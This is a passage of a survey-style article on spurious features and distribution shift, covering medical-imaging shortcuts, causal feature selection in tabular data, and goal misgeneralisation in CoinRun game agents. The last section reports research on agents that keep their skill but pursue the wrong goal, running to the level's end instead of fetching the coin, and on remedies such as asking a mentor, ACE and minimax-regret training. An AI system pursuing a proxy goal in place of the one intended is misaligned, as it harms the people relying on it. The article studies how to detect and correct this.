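When a model separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the most influential words was "wiring". The X-rays that best matched it showed pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Like a chest drain, these indicate that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. The researchers did not add or remove wires to confirm that the model relied on them.

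They did run such a test for skin cancer. The words "tattoo" and "purpura" corresponded to the ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. Adding blue and purple dots to pictures of skin made one model more likely to answer "malignant". When the prompt included a few worked examples, the dots still had this effect on dark skin but not on light skin. A shortcut can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the model's training.

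The method needs access to a model's internal workings, so Janizek and colleagues could not apply it to commercial systems. They used small, openly available models from the OpenFlamingo family, which may not behave like the best current ones. In tests with artificial shortcuts, the method also failed to detect reliance on an object's position in the picture, such as left or right.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

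Recent evaluations still find large drops in performance between hospitals. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a network for detecting tuberculosis was almost perfect on held-out X-rays from its training source but did much worse on two outside collections. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the size of the drop depended more on the collections involved than on the type of network.

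But part of the loss may come from the *threshold*, the score above which a network reports a disease. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For one of the networks, the average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably more accurate. (The two comparisons cover different sets of conditions.)

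With the thresholds chosen at NIH, however, the same network found only one of the 121 Stanford X-rays with fluid in the lung tissue. At NIH it had found 42% of such cases. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUC above 0.82 for this condition, but almost all their scores were below the threshold. In the 2025 evaluation, by contrast, networks at new hospitals typically still found most of the sick patients but raised more false alarms.

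Attribution maps did not show which individual answers were wrong. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map focused on the chest and combined this with the network's confidence. The combination never detected errors meaningfully better than confidence alone, and for one network it did worse in Hanoi. A more concentrated map was a slight sign of error at NIH but a sign of a correct answer in Hanoi.

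Where the ranking is still accurate, a hospital could choose new thresholds using its own labelled X-rays. That requires enough patients with each condition, and the 720 X-rays from Stanford included only 10 with a lung lesion. A ranking that is good overall can also fail for some groups. For example, OODSelect found a set of X-rays on which the better models did worse.

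## Sixteen prediction tasks: do causal features travel better?

Causal features are hard to identify in an X-ray, because a network learns its own features from the pixels. They are easier to identify in tables, because the columns have names, such as age or income, and outside research often shows which of them influence the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used such tables to test whether models trained on causal features do better in new domains. For each of 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they trained models in some domains and tested them in others.

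### Sorting the columns

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research, information from government institutions and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. A longer list of "arguably causal" features also included those that the target might influence in return and those whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain. In one task, the target was whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains were racial groups.

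| Group | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|
| Causal | education, sex, marital status, past smoking |
| Added to make the arguably causal list | obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, use of health care |
| Anti-causal | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

Obesity is on the longer list because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Health insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get insured.

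The strict list was often very short. In two intensive care tasks, it had 5 of the 7,491 columns, while the longer list had 1,445.

Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each list. These included ensembles of decision trees, neural networks, and methods meant to cope with distribution shift, such as group DRO. They also tried five causal methods, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main comparison used about 42,000 models.

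### Using every column

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. The models that used the arguably causal list did at least as well as those that used the strict list in every task. In seven tasks, the models that used the strict list did little more than give everyone the most common answer.

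A less accurate model might still lose less accuracy in a new domain, so Nastl and Hardt also measured that loss. In seven tasks, the models with every feature lost significantly less than those with the strict list. The strict-list models did better only in predicting hospital deaths, where they again gave the most common answer.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. One possible reason is that a feature affects accuracy only when it changes an answer. A symptom that doubles the odds of a disease changes nobody's answer if everyone's probability is below a third, but it can change the answer for people whose other features already put their probability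 between a third and a half.

The causal methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes automatically didn't help much either. Invariant causal prediction classified any feature as a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which seems backwards.

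Some of the features are probably on the wrong list. To see whether this mattered, Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added others to the longer list, and tried 500 random selections of features per task. The only exception to the main result was in predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where accuracy in the new domain improved when they removed the column for the skill the question tested. This isn't evidence for relying on causal features, since the skill almost certainly affects whether the student gets the answer right.

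The differences were sometimes small. For diabetes, all the accuracies in the new domain were within about one percentage point of each other, including the accuracy of always predicting the same answer. Accuracy doesn't distinguish predictors well when most people share one answer, but Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions when they gave both answers equal weight.

For data like these, they recommend building the best possible model from all the available features. They suggest that the domains may differ mainly in how common each kind of person is. If people with identical records have the same chance of the outcome everywhere, the best rule in one domain is the best in all of them.

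This advice may need care with very large data sets. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on up to about ten million rows. At first, performance in familiar and new conditions mostly improved together. Beyond about a million rows, more data sometimes improved performance in familiar conditions but worsened it in new ones, especially for neural networks whose settings had been chosen on familiar data. Choosing the settings on data closer to the new conditions generally prevented the decline.

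### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the study had not really tested the theory. They looked at the income, public health insurance and voting tasks, the three in which using every feature had helped most. Nastl and Hardt had published charts of how much each feature's relationship with the target changed between domains. Some of the largest changes were for features on the causal lists, such as place of birth and race in the income task and age in the insurance task. For many features on neither list, the relationship hardly changed.

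This is odd if a causal mechanism is supposed to stay the same. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were on the wrong lists or unrecorded variables were interfering. In both cases the theory's assumptions fail, and we should expect a model with access to the stable non-causal features to predict better.

The charts may be weaker evidence than this suggests. Under the theory, the target has a stable relationship with all its direct causes taken together, but its relationship with one cause can change just because another cause became more common, even if every mechanism stays the same.

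To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues generated artificial data from the equation

```
y = a·x + s·(b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …) + noise
```

where *x* is the causal feature and the *r*'s are the others. They trained linear models with *s* = 1, then tested them with *s* = 1 and with *s* = −1, which reverses the relationship between the *r*'s and the answer. The model that used everything won the first test, and the model that used only *x* won the second.

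We can calculate the point at which one approach becomes more accurate than the other. Suppose the features are independent, they and the noise each have variance 1, and *B* is the sum of the squared *b*'s. The mean squared errors are then as follows.

| Value of *s* in the new environment | Every feature | *x* alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 1 + *B* |
| ½ | 1 + *B*/4 | 1 + *B*/4 |
| 0 (relationship gone) | 1 + *B* | 1 |
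| −1 (reversed) | 1 + 4*B* | 1 + *B* |

So the relationship has to lose more than half its strength before *x* alone is the better choice. The test is also more about stability than causation. If the equation is read literally, the *r*'s influence *y*, so they are causes whose effect has changed sign.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt say their results contradict only the idea that the theory's assumptions are realistic for such tables, not the theory itself. They add that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. Their study tests the practical advice to pick out the known causes among the recorded columns and drop the rest. This was bad advice on these 16 tasks, and Machlanski and colleagues help to explain why.

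Both papers also allow that causal methods could help in some tasks. Nastl and Hardt point to predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system. But ordinary models probably do well partly for reasons other than the abundance of causal features in the usual tables. *When Shift Happens* (2025) varied the mix of causal and anti-causal features in simulated data. Ordinary models generally performed well even when many features were effects of the answer, although no method was always best.

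### A cause that nobody recorded

Missing causes are likely to be common, since few tables contain everything that influences a person's income or health. The example by Zuo and Wang, whose results for two particular shifts came up in connection with invariant risk minimisation, is simple enough to work through in full:

```
Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
X = C₁ − C₂ + noise
```

*Y* is the answer, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are its causes. Only *C*₂ and *X* are recorded. The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

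With *C*₂ alone, the best prediction of *Y* is *C*₂. It leaves out *C*₁ and the noise in *Y*, so its error is 1 + 1 = 2.

*X* is a proxy for *C*₁. Adding *C*₂ to it gives *X* + *C*₂ = *C*₁ + noise, which is a noisy reading of the missing cause. Half of the variance in this reading comes from *C*₁ and half from the noise, so the best estimate of *C*₁ is half the reading. The best prediction of *Y* is therefore

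```
C₂ + ½(X + C₂)  =  1.5·C₂ + 0.5·X
```

This misses half of *C*₁, adds half of the noise in *X*, and still misses the noise in *Y*. Its error is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5, so using the non-causal feature reduces the error by a quarter.

Now suppose that we keep both rules as they are and use them somewhere else.

| Change in the new environment | Error with *C*₂ alone | Error with *C*₂ and *X* |
|---|---|---|
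| none | 2 | 1.5 |
| *X* gains noise with variance *d*² | 2 | 1.5 + *d*²/4 |
| *C*₁ rises by *d* on average | 2 + *d*² | 1.5 + *d*²/4 |

Extra noise in *X* enters the prediction at half its size, so it adds a quarter of its variance to the error. Using *X* becomes a mistake once *d*² exceeds 2, meaning the extra noise has more than twice the variance of the original noise.

When *C*₁ rises by *d*, the rule that uses only *C*₂ is wrong by *d* on average, which adds *d*² to its error. The other rule's prediction rises by *d*/2 because it uses *X*, so it is wrong by only *d*/2.

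Zuo and Wang's figures differ from these because they fit their rules to a pool of disturbed and undisturbed environments. The pooled rule gives *X* a weight of about 0.46 instead of 0.5 in their main simulation, and it also absorbs some of the shifts in *C*₁. By their formula, dropping *X* is then worthwhile only if the extra noise in *X* has a variance of at least about 3.9.

### Reading the new environment before choosing

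No fixed choice of features is best in every row of that table. Zuo and Wang's method for learning when to use a proxy, which they call *environment-adaptive covariate selection*, picks the features ("covariates") for each new place as follows:

1. Fit a separate rule for each candidate set of features, using all the training environments together.
2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for instance by their spreads and correlations, and record each rule's error there.
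3. Learn which summaries go with which rule having the lower error. In the main simulation, a small decision tree does this.
4. In the new environment, compute the same summary from unlabelled inputs and use the rule it points to.

The method doesn't require anyone to specify which features are causal. In the main simulation, the average error was 2.11 for this method, 2.29 for always using *X* and 3.38 for never using it. However, the method needs reasonably good training data. With few training environments and very noisy answers, its error was 2.80, compared with 2.49 for always using *X*.

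The example also shows how much accuracy is lost when two shifts look the same in the recorded features. Suppose one new environment adds noise with a variance of 4 to *C*₁, and another adds the same noise to *X*. In both, the variance of *X* rises from 3 to 7 and *X* has the same relationship with *C*₂, so the method has to make the same choice for both. The rules from the undisturbed data give the following errors.

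| Where the extra noise is | Error with *C*₂ alone | Error with *C*₂ and *X* |
|---|---|---|
| in *C*₁ | 6 | 2.5 |
| in *X* | 2 | 2.5 |

Keeping *X* is right only in the first of the two places. To choose correctly, someone would have to know which disturbance is likely or collect some answers. In this example, the penalty is 3.5 for wrongly dropping *X* and 0.5 for wrongly keeping it, so keeping it would be the sensible choice unless noise in *X* were much more likely than the other disturbance.

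Zuo and Wang also tried the method on real data. One task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather measurements, with each day as an environment. Their method's error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear rule. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, so it predicted the average instead, with an error of 47.4. Another task was to predict incomes in census data, with each state as an environment. The errors were 0.614 for their method and 0.617 for least squares.

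A more flexible model, which let the weight of every feature change with the summary of the day, did better on the bicycle data, with an error of 30.4. That flexibility is risky when the new place is unlike anything in training. With one kind of summary, the flexible model's error on Alaskan incomes was 24.1, compared with 0.89 for Zuo and Wang's method and 0.78 for least squares. Their method can only choose among or average rules that it fitted to the pooled data, so it is less likely to make very large errors.

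### Settling on a compromise beforehand

A batch of inputs from the new place isn't always available. *Anchor regression* needs none, because it chooses one rule in advance. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from variables that nothing else in the system influences, such as the environment an example came from, and call them anchors. If *e* is a rule's signed error on an example and *m* is the average of *e* in that example's environment, the method minimises

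```
average of (e − m)²  +  γ · average of m²
```

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises rules that predict too high in some environments and too low in others. Under a linear model, the resulting rule minimises the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those seen in training, and γ sets how large those shifts may be.

In their example, an unrecorded variable *H* influences both a recorded cause *X* and the answer *Y*:

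```
X = A + H + noise        (A is −1 in one environment and +1 in the other)
Y = X + 2H + noise
```

*H* and the noise terms again have variances of 1. The causal effect of *X* on *Y* is 1, but *X* also carries information about *H*, so a weight above 1 predicts better in the training data. Minimising the expression above gives *X* a weight of (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). This is 1.67 for least squares and 1.29 for γ = 5, and it approaches 1 as γ grows. The table shows the errors when a new environment replaces *A* with a fixed shift.

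| Shift in *X* | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5 |

The causal rule does not get worse as the shift grows, but it is the best of the three only when the shift exceeds about 3.5, well over three times the shifts in the training data. Setting γ to 5 guarantees the smallest worst-case error for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.2.

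How steady the causal rule is also depends on which variable shifts. If *H* shifts by *t* instead, the causal rule's error grows by 4*t*², while the error of least squares grows by only 1.8*t*². Zuo and Wang's example shows the same weakness. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar case, in which the causal effect predicted worse than both least squares and anchor regression for every size of shift in *H*.

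Making γ very large in anchor regression is not a reliable way to find causes, either. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the weights do not approach the causal ones however large γ becomes. The penalty depends only on average errors, and a non-causal rule can also balance those across environments.

On the bicycle data, Zuo and Wang chose γ by testing values on held-out training days. The best value was γ = 1 every time, which reduced anchor regression to least squares. Held-out days from the same two years contain few extreme shifts, so this procedure will rarely select a γ that protects much against them.

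### Starting from a stable feature

Zuo and Wang's method uses unlabelled inputs to decide whether to use a feature whose weight is already fixed. The method in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, which corrected the cow and camel model in a new place, uses them to relearn the feature's weight in each place, so it can use even a feature whose meaning has reversed. It learns the weight from the predictions of a stable feature, which can be weak as long as it is better than chance and there are enough unlabelled examples.

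The paper's proof requires the two features to err independently. The researchers also tested their method on artificial data that broke this requirement, because the stable feature directly influenced the unstable one. The method was still 88.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for invariant risk minimisation and 11.6% for ordinary training. The researchers aren't sure why it worked so well.

The gains on real pictures were smaller. One set of tests used photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, with one style held out each time. The method scored 71.8% on sketches, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training, but gained only 1 to 3 points on each of the other styles. On tissue slides from a new hospital, all the methods performed similarly once properly tuned.

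The larger difficulty is finding a stable feature. When *C*₁ can shift in Zuo and Wang's example, neither *C*₂ nor *X* has a stable relationship with *Y*, separately or together. The average of *Y* for a given *C*₂ changes with the average of *C*₁, and *X* only partly reflects that change. A method that takes its provisional answers from *C*₂ would then learn from answers that are off by an unknown amount.

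### Causal structure as a hint

All this evidence is against discarding non-causal features, but causal knowledge might still help in a less drastic way. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses it to guide *automated feature engineering*, in which a program builds new features by combining columns, for example by dividing one by another. There are too many combinations to try them all.

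CAFE first runs an algorithm that estimates which columns influence which others. It then sorts the columns into direct causes of the value being predicted, indirect causes, and everything else. Three learning programs choose a group to draw from, an operation to apply, and a group to combine it with. They receive a reward when a new feature improves predictions, and a larger one when the improvement comes from causal features. CAFE doesn't exclude any columns, so it can still use a non-causal one that improves predictions.

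CAFE scored higher than eight other feature-building methods on 14 of 15 standard data sets. These tests used held-out rows of the same data, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform in new environments. To test that, Malarkkan and colleagues disturbed the inputs without changing the mechanisms, which satisfies the theory's assumptions by design. Under these disturbances, CAFE's performance fell a third to a quarter as much as that of its strongest competitors.

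A less artificial test used census data. The researchers trained models on data from California and tested them on data from Texas and Ohio, and also trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018 data. CAFE kept 91% to 95% of its original performance. GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance, did worse than the original columns alone in two of the three tests, so building features from whatever correlates with the answer can do harm in a new place.

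Groups based on correlation improved scores by 2% to 6% over random groups of the same sizes, and causal groups improved them by 5% to 12%. The benefit therefore came at least partly from how the columns were grouped.

However, the result depends heavily on the algorithm that looks for the causes. When Malarkkan and colleagues replaced it with a faster one on eight data sets, CAFE's score was lower than the one they list for GRFG on seven of them. This suggests that CAFE did not keep the substantial gains over correlation-based methods that they reported. The original algorithm also assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones, the assumption that most likely failed in Nastl and Hardt's data.

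## The game agent that ran past the coin

Models that predict diseases or incomes only give answers, but in *reinforcement learning* a program called an *agent* takes a series of actions. It receives a numerical reward when it achieves something, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. An agent can also rely on a spurious feature, and it may then pursue the wrong goal with great skill.

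The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts on the far left of each level, and a coin lies on the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of which move, and touching any obstacle kills the character. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this kind, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In training, reaching the end and getting the coin had always happened together, just as the tanks and the clouds had always appeared together in the tank story.

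### Skill and goal

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains capable in new circumstances but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. To illustrate a loss of skill instead, they altered the contrast of the picture the agent receives, which stopped it from playing competently. They consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous, because an incompetent agent only causes accidents, while a competent one can reach arbitrarily bad situations.

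They also give a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the agent heading for some goal or by it merely reacting in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low but the path is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

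"Goal" here only describes behaviour, and several goals may describe it equally well. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it was trying to move right. But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to that estimate. So these two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

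In a maze variant of the experiment, the agent could not rely on position. It learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so nothing in the agent's training made this choice a mistake.

### How many moved coins it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in between 0% and 20% of the levels. Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when only 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, and rarer still with more. A reader of the graph in the group's earlier account, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), remarked that 2% cut these failures to about a third. The same reader noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share of these levels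 rose, so part of the gain in pursuing the right goal came with a loss of skill.

The moved coins don't have to be spread over the whole level. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment with coins placed in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere. In a maze, though, when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

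### When two goals fit equally well

Suppose the coin was never moved during training, and the agent then meets one in a new place. If it recognises that two goals fit its experience, it can do better than pick one. It can take an action that is acceptable under both, look for a situation that would distinguish them, or ask which is intended.

Suppose a game like CoinRun continues after the character picks up the coin. Achieving the right goal earns 10 points. Pursuing both possible goals takes longer and risks meeting another monster, so it earns only 7 on average. Asking a person which goal is right subtracts *c* points.

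| Action | If the coin is the goal | If the end is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coin only | 10 | 0 |
| Run to the end only | 0 | 10 |
| Fetch the coin, then run to the end | 7 | 7 |
| Ask, then pursue the right goal | 10 − *c* | 10 − *c* |

If both goals are equally likely, either gamble is worth 5 on average and doing both is worth 7, so asking is best when *c* is below 3. If the agent is 90% sure that the coin is the goal, fetching it is worth 9 on average, so asking is best only when *c* is below 1. In general, if *p* is the probability that the coin is the goal, asking is best when *c* is less than the smallest of 3, 10*p* and 10(1 − *p*).

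Asking becomes much more attractive if a wrong choice can do harm. Suppose that taking the coin when the end is the goal does 90 points of damage. If the agent is 90% confident that the coin is the goal, fetching it is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, and doing both is worth −2. The best choice without asking is to run to the end, which is worth 1, so an answer is worth up to 9 points. Repetition on its own also makes asking more attractive, because one answer settles the question for every later level. With even odds and 100 levels to play, that answer is worth up to 300 points.

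### Asking too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help. They trained the agent with the coin at the end of each level, as usual, and trained the expert on levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever the agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. They compared methods that asked equally often, rather than penalizing the agent for asking.

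In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure of its next move, for instance when even its most probable action had a low probability. This worked better than never asking, but significantly worse than asking at random moments. The agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. In other methods, the agent asked when the picture, or its internal representation of the picture, looked unlike those in training. These methods did about as well as asking at random.

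The reason seems to be that an ordinary agent has learned only one goal, and a coin in the wrong place doesn't make it less sure of that goal. To test how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a program on the moved-coin levels themselves to decide when to ask. When the program was given the picture, it asked in 11.4% of the steps with a coin in view and never in the others. When it was given only the agent's internal representation, it asked less often with a coin in view than without one, and relied on ledges instead.

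Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, since jbkjr and Langosco found that parts of their agent did respond to coins, though inconsistently once the coins had moved. Either way, an agent is unlikely to ask about the coin if the coin does not affect its uncertainty.

### Keeping more than one hypothesis

A better approach is to have the system work out which interpretations fit its training data. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) includes this problem in its research agenda, under the name *inductive ambiguity identification*. A talk on that agenda, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), connects the problem with KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a program must either answer accurately or output "I don't know".

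The simplest KWIK method lists every rule that fits the examples so far. If all of them give the same answer for a new input, the program gives that answer. Otherwise it asks for the right answer and crosses out the rules that got it wrong. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a list of *N* rules needs at most *N* − 1 questions. The guarantee requires that the right rule is on the list, and nobody can list all the rules that a neural network might learn.

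*Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee, Yao and Finn, settles for a few rules that differ as much as possible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a paper named after the game, summarise the method. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, and uses extra examples from the new circumstances that nobody has labelled. With two heads, it minimises roughly

```
errors of both heads on the labelled examples
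   +  λ · (mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled ones)
```

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Suppose the unlabelled examples are photographs in which tanks and clouds occur independently, each in half of the pictures. Two heads that both detect clouds always agree, so they share one bit per picture. A cloud head and a tank head share none, so the penalty favours one of each. Someone then picks the right head, for example by labelling a few pictures on which the two disagree. But if the unlabelled photographs showed only tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine, every accurate pair of heads would share one bit, and the penalty would no longer favour one of each.

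Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. When a picture shows the same handwritten digit twice, one above the other, people see two features, the upper digit and the lower. A network could use hundreds, because any curve of either digit is enough to classify the picture. Unlabelled pictures in which the two digits differ show which of these features can vary independently, and so which interpretations are worth considering.

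Armstrong calls the general task *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept sensibly to circumstances where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. There may be more than one sensible extension. "Temperature", for instance, now has a precise meaning in physics but still also refers to how hot a day feels. Asking a person which extension to use helps only if that person has an answer.

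### The ACE agent

Armstrong and colleagues applied these ideas to CoinRun with ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Their agent learned as follows:

1. Train on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, and record which situations brought a reward and which did not. Each record contains the last two images and the agent's action.
2. Explore 50 levels with the coin in a random place, mainly by moving right, and save the images from the first 50 steps of each. The agent gets no information about rewards here.
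3. Compare the new images with the old records, and produce two candidate reward functions that both fit the records. One turned out to reward reaching the end, and the other getting the coin.
4. Show a person one image that scores highly under each candidate, and ask which is right.
5. Train for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as the reward.

A "prudent" version skips the question and maximises the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with moved coins and compared them with a simple program that always moves or jumps to the right.

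| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE, no question | 65.4% |
| ACE, one question | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent did barely better than the program that ignores everything, and the difference may be due only to its skill at avoiding monsters. The one-bit answer to a single question raised the prudent agent's score from 65.4% to 71.7%. In one level, both the ordinary agent and the ACE agent jumped over the coin, but only the ACE agent went back for it.

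The word "solving" in the paper's subtitle overstates the result, since the agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. Some of those misses may be due to a lack of skill. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare ACE with an agent trained with the true reward on levels where the coin had been moved. ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it produces its candidates, which is the hardest step. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman report that the same technology recovered a tank detector from a re-creation of the biased tank photographs, but they give no accuracy figures and do not describe the method.

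Averaging over the candidate goals can also favor an action that does harm under one of them. An action worth 30 points under one candidate and −10 under the other averages 10, so it beats an action worth 7 under both. An agent that has to be safe under every plausible goal should compare the worst cases instead.

A more basic objection is that a capable agent would not need ACE. It would notice that the coin had moved, try one goal, and see whether a reward arrived. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* similarly argues that any AI able to do scientific research must already be able to hold conflicting hypotheses, devise safe tests that distinguish between them using few resources, and act cautiously in the meantime.

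In the pay-off table, an agent that tests by fetching the coin first, and runs on only if no reward appears, scores 10 if the coin is the goal and 7 if it isn't, or 8.5 on average with even odds. For a single level, asking is then worthwhile only if it lowers the score by less than 1.5, instead of 3. But the test requires a reward that the agent can observe, and ACE's new levels provided none. In many real tasks, too, nothing in the surroundings reveals what the person who set the task had in mind, so the agent can find out only by asking. The objection also doesn't help with the many systems that are too limited to think of a test but can still do damage.

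### Choosing training levels by regret

If developers can still change the training, they can look for levels in which the two goals conflict. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues automate this search in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). An agent's *regret* on a level is the best achievable score minus its own score.

```
ordinary training:   maximise the average score over a fixed mix of levels
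minimax regret:      minimise the highest regret on any level
```

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the goals conflict in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training can end with any agent whose average score is within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, it may end with this one. In CoinRun with 2% of the coins moved, an agent that always ran right would lose less than 1% of the reward, because it would still collect more than half of the moved coins. Langosco and colleagues' agents mostly learned to go for the coin despite this small incentive, so the theorem shows only that this failure is possible.

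With minimax regret, an adversary program selects the levels on which the agent's regret is highest. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so it gets more and more of those levels. An ideal agent would have no regret on any level, so an agent within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε on every level and on any mix of levels. Selecting levels by low scores would not work as well, because the adversary could fill the training with unsolvable levels. Selecting by regret avoids this because the regret on an unsolvable level is zero.

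The idea resembles group DRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest error, but it doesn't require labeled groups. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it in three maze games. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until the goals conflicted in about 10% of the levels in two games and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer such levels. The strongest of them, which edits levels to make new ones and uses the best possible score on each, led to the right goal in all three games even when the goals conflicted in only one level in 100,000.

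In practice, nobody knows the best possible score, so a program has to estimate it, for example from the best score so far. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, high scores were hard to reach by chance on the important levels, so the estimates were too low, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. The regret methods also failed when the goals never conflicted in the original levels, unless the edits could create such a conflict. The approach also requires a correct reward on the unusual levels, which the ACE agent lacked.

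### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Developers might also try to find out an agent's goal before they use it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose decision rules form a readable tree. In a game where the target was always in the top right corner, the tree's rules worked for that layout, but anyone reading them could see that the agent had not learned to reach the target in general.

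Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goal from its training. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession, then gave them choices between pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

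In their model, each feature has a value, and training on a target raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed total. Suppose the total is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next target is a red ring, red already contributes 2, so training adds 1 to each feature, raising red to 3 and ring to 1. The agent would then prefer a red cross, with a total of 5, to the red ring it was trained on last, with a total of 4.

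In the experiments, values from the first stage also persisted, and a feature common to both targets interfered with learning the new feature, much as a learned shortcut suppresses other features in a classifier. The full model, which also accounts for some features being easier to learn, predicted the choices of agents with two targets after being fitted only to agents with one. However, a version that ignored the order of the targets did almost as well. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, with one type of network and in one kind of maze.

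## Language models: word overlap, sentence form and answer length

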